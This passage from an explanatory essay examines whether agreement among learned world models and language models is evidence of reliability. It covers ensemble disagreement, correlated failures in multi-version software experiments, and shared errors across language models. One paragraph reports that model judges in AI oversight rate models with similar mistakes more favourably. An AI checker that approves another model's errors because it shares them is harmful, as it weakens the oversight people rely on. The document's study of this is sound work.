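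Small errors in a model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If the robot takes ten steps a second and *ε* is one in a million, this minimum is 0.9994 for a minute but only 0.75 for an eight-hour shift. Ammann suggests engineers could adjust how far ahead they verify the system's outputs. Splitting the shift into 480 one-minute proofs would not make it safer by itself, since the product of their probabilities is still 0.75. It would help if the robot checked before each minute that the office still fitted the model, and stopped if it did not.

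## Judging agreement among learned world models

The engineers wrote the delivery robot's three models by hand, so a buyer could find the walking speed in them and question it. Many robots instead use a learned world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what follows each action. Such a network holds its assumptions in millions of numbers that nobody can read as statements, so engineers can't replace one assumption and keep the rest. They often train several networks and treat agreement among them as a sign that a prediction is reliable.

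Agreement among learned world models, unlike agreement among Schelling's checkerboards, can be evidence about the world because the networks learned from recordings of the systems they model. But networks that learned from the same recordings may have learned the same mistakes.

### How engineers build and use an ensemble

Engineers call a set of models for the same job an ensemble. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) follows a common recipe, which is to train one network design several times, from different random starting weights and on different random samples of the recordings. Each member predicts an average outcome and a variance around it. The variance of the whole ensemble is then

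(the mean of the members' variances) + (the variance of the members' averages).

The first part represents chance in the surroundings, such as a person who may turn either way. The second part, the members' disagreement, represents what they haven't learned, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that a single network tends to be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data, and that disagreement in an ensemble signals that the members are extrapolating.

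Engineers draw each random sample with replacement, usually making it as large as the full set of recordings, so any given recording is missing from about 37 per cent of samples. Suppose that only one recording shows someone stepping out of a doorway. In an ensemble of five, there is about an 89 per cent chance that some members have learned from it and others haven't, in which case they may disagree about doorways. If no recording shows this, the members disagree only if they happen to extrapolate differently. Engineers can make the members differ more by giving them different designs and data.

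To make a planner cautious, engineers subtract a penalty for disagreement from each plan's predicted reward. Suppose five models predict how close a robot will come to a person. On the usual route they predict gaps of 1.2, 1.3, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.25 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. On a shortcut they predict 0.2, 1.3, 0.9, 1.8 and 0.6 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.55. If the predicted rewards are 8 and 10, and the penalty is 5 times the standard deviation, the usual route scores about 7.8 and the shortcut about 7.2, so the planner chooses the usual route. If all five models had wrongly predicted a gap of 1.25 metres on the shortcut, the shortcut would have had no penalty and the planner would have chosen it.

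*IPD* (2026) measures disagreement by how far the members' whole probability distributions diverge. Other planners stop simulating a sequence of events once the members disagree too much. A robot can instead use disagreement as a reward for exploring places where it needs more data.

### What agreement has to mean

Suppose three models always predict a clear path when the path is clear. When someone is about to step into it, each model wrongly predicts a clear path 3 per cent of the time. A clear-path prediction from one model therefore multiplies the odds that the path is clear by 1/0.03, or about 33. If all three predict a clear path, the odds are multiplied by about 37,000 if the models miss people independently, but only by 33, the same as for one model, if they always miss the same people.

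Engineers who rely on agreement therefore need to know how often all the models fail together.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers met this problem in the 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. The method's supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently.

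Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work doesn't make failures independent. Let θ be the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. If we choose two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². The probability of a joint failure on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

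(the mean of θ)² + the variance of θ.

Independence would give only the first term, so it holds only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that θ is 0.5 on 5 per cent of inputs and 0.005 on the rest. The mean of θ is then about 0.03, so under independence two programs would fail together on about 0.09 per cent of inputs. They actually fail together on 1.25 per cent, about 14 times as many, and nearly all of these are hard inputs. Three programs fail together on 0.625 per cent of inputs, about 240 times as many as under independence. If the three models of the robot's path miss people in this pattern, their agreement multiplies the odds by 160 instead of by tens of thousands.

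The programmers in this calculation never talk to each other or copy code, but their programs' failures coincide because some inputs are hard for everyone. If θ is 1 on some inputs, no number of programs will reveal the failure. The doorways could be inputs of this kind for models that learned only from recordings of open corridors.

If more than half of all programmers would fail on an input, adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong majority more likely on that input. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how the share of programmers who would fail varies from input to input, so they used distributions they thought plausible.

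### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested independence directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on another million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of an extensively tested program.

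Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would be expected to happen about 127 times. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Programs written at different universities still failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures, but there were 325.

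Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle they form being either zero or 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

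The experiment covered one application, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program, because large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can now write them cheaply.

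### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. For a set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

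These figures don't measure how often two models are wrong at once, which matters more for safety. They also don't show that the models copied from each other, since one wrong answer may be more plausible than the rest. But on Eckhardt and Lee's account, if the same cases are difficult for both models, that is enough to make their agreement weak evidence.

In a test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so Orzack and Sober's first condition almost always held. But when the models disagreed, their votes didn't show which one was right.

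Unanimous answers were more reliable. The 15 models were all wrong together on only 1.6 per cent of questions, so if they had all agreed on half of the questions, at most 3.2 per cent of those answers would have been wrong. But 1.6 per cent is still far higher than independent errors would produce. If 15 models each failed independently on 30 per cent of questions, all of them would fail together on about one question in 70 million.

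*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the earlier formula the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation arises because an unforeseeable event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. The article gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research.

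Shared errors also weaken AI oversight, in which one model evaluates or trains another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for chance. Simpler versions of this measure use

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, both will be right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If this actually happens on 94 per cent of questions, the score is the excess over 82 per cent divided by the largest possible excess, which is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave to every option.

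In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, though the study compared only models from different developers. If engineers use one language model to write a world model and another to check it, the checker may therefore approve an omission it would have made itself.

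### Disagreement among learned world models

Researchers have also tested whether disagreement among learned world models reveals the models' errors. In 2022, other researchers reported that planners' penalties for disagreement did not consistently track those errors. More recent studies show where disagreement fails to indicate error.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer, a widely used design that compresses camera images into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, including running and hopping, and measured disagreement among five predictors. They then had the model predict 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting points and compared the predicted body positions with those in the simulator.

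From unfamiliar starting points, the five predictors' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar ones, while the error in the body positions kept growing. The imagined sequences seemed to drift towards situations common in the training data, where all five predictors agreed, though Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for this as qualitative. The model also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. All five predictors worked from the internal state of a single world model, so the experiment doesn't show that five complete models would fail in the same way.

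Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors that had different starting weights but shared one image-processing network. Vakalis measured the rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error. This is 1 if greater disagreement always goes with greater error and 0 if the two are unrelated. It was 0.68 when the simulated robot acted much as it had in training, but only 0.03 when it acted at random.

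Vakalis also compared the predicted effects of small changes in action with their real effects. On a running task, three versions of another model gave worse predictions than assuming the changes had no effect. All three still represented the robot's current speed well enough to pass a separate test. On a second task, only one of three versions failed this badly, so different starting weights sometimes do lead to different errors.

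Disagreement can also miss a single obstacle. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) describes a driving model that loses information about obstacles when it predicts the road ahead. When a case with an obstacle was paired at random with one without, disagreement was higher in the case with the obstacle only about 52 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### How far diversity helps

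Ensembles can still be useful despite these failures. An overconfident network gives some real dangers almost no probability, and combining several networks widens the range of predicted outcomes wherever they disagree. Vakalis found that disagreement remained informative for two other families of models, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a measure of how unfamiliar the situation was made these rankings slightly worse, although it had helped in the original family. But a good ranking doesn't show that the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10 per cent probability happen about 10 per cent of the time. Earlier research also found that ensembles' uncertainty estimates become less reliable as conditions move away from the training data.

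Comparing models can still reveal some of their errors even when they share many others. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote among five versions fails about a hundredth as often as a single version, although the improvement would be more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. A cautious robot can stop if any one model predicts a collision, instead of following the majority. In the earlier example, this reduces the share of people it misses from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but it also causes more false alarms. If each of ten models raises a false alarm independently in 2 per cent of encounters, the robot stops unnecessarily in about 18 per cent.

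Engineers can also design for diversity. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and so never fail together. Knight and Leveson suggested that software designers copy hardware designers, who look for ways several parts could fail at once and change the design to prevent them. Engineers could train one of the robot's models on recordings from a ceiling camera. On Schupbach's account, that model would be more useful than many retrained copies, because it could rule out the explanation that the other models agree because they all miss hidden people.

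Using language models from different companies has reduced their shared errors only modestly. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for other features. In the smaller set the difference was about 2 points, far less than the 27-point gap between the 60 per cent agreement observed and the 33 per cent expected by chance. Goel and colleagues found preliminary signs that changing the network design may not be enough to prevent shared errors either.

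They did find a benefit from diversity in training. When a weaker model labelled data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This held across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, though the relationship was much weaker after allowing for differences in accuracy. They say that how to make a model less similar to others without reducing its abilities is an open problem.

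### Testing a claim of agreement

Suppose the engineers replace the robot's handwritten models with three learned ones and claim that a path is safe whenever all three predict that it is clear. They should first count how often all three fail together on data that none of them trained on. That data should come from whole buildings kept out of training, because two frames from the same video may be nearly identical. It should also cover changed conditions, because *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that even mild changes in appearance, such as a different colour or background, made most models' plans succeed much less often. Prediction error was a poor guide to which plans failed, so the engineers should count the people the models miss instead of averaging errors over whole images.

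Their results for 1,000 people who step into the robot's path in each setting might look like this:

| Setting | Missed by each model | Missed by all three, if independent | Missed by all three, as counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors like those in training | 30 | 0.03 | 6 |
| A new building | 200 | 8 | 120 |

In the new building, agreement multiplies the odds that the path is clear by only about 8, instead of the 125 that independence would imply.

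The test should include paths that the planner chooses. Suppose the planner compares 10,000 routes, and on five of them all three models miss a person. A route picked at random has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one of these five. But the five may look fastest because the models predict no one to wait for, and then the planner will choose one of them.

The engineers should next trace what the models have in common, such as recordings, simulators, labels and any earlier network they started from. This can reveal gaps that the test data share, but documents may not list every connection. Kim and colleagues found that two language models, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were directly linked.

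They should then search for inputs on which all three models are wrong. In a simulator or on a closed course, they can vary the doorways, lighting and crowds, and look for cases where every model predicts a clear path but someone is in the way. They should pay particular attention to cases where the models disagree little, because the planner's penalty can't catch them. Training on such a case may fix only that case, so the engineers need new ones for the next test.

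Testing can't establish extremely low rates of joint failure. To be 95 per cent confident that all the models fail together less than once in a billion encounters, the engineers would need about three billion encounters without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace them. Counting joint failures also can't turn a proof in each learned model into a guarantee, since at least one of the models would still have to be a sound abstraction.

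Instead of "the path is safe", the engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that, in corridors like those in training, no more than about 1.2 per cent of the people who step into the robot's path go unnoticed by all three models. If someone steps into its path ten times a day, all three could still miss a person about every eight days, so the robot needs another way to detect people. The claim doesn't cover the new building, where the models missed 12 per cent, and the engineers have to count the misses again whenever they retrain the models or change the planner.
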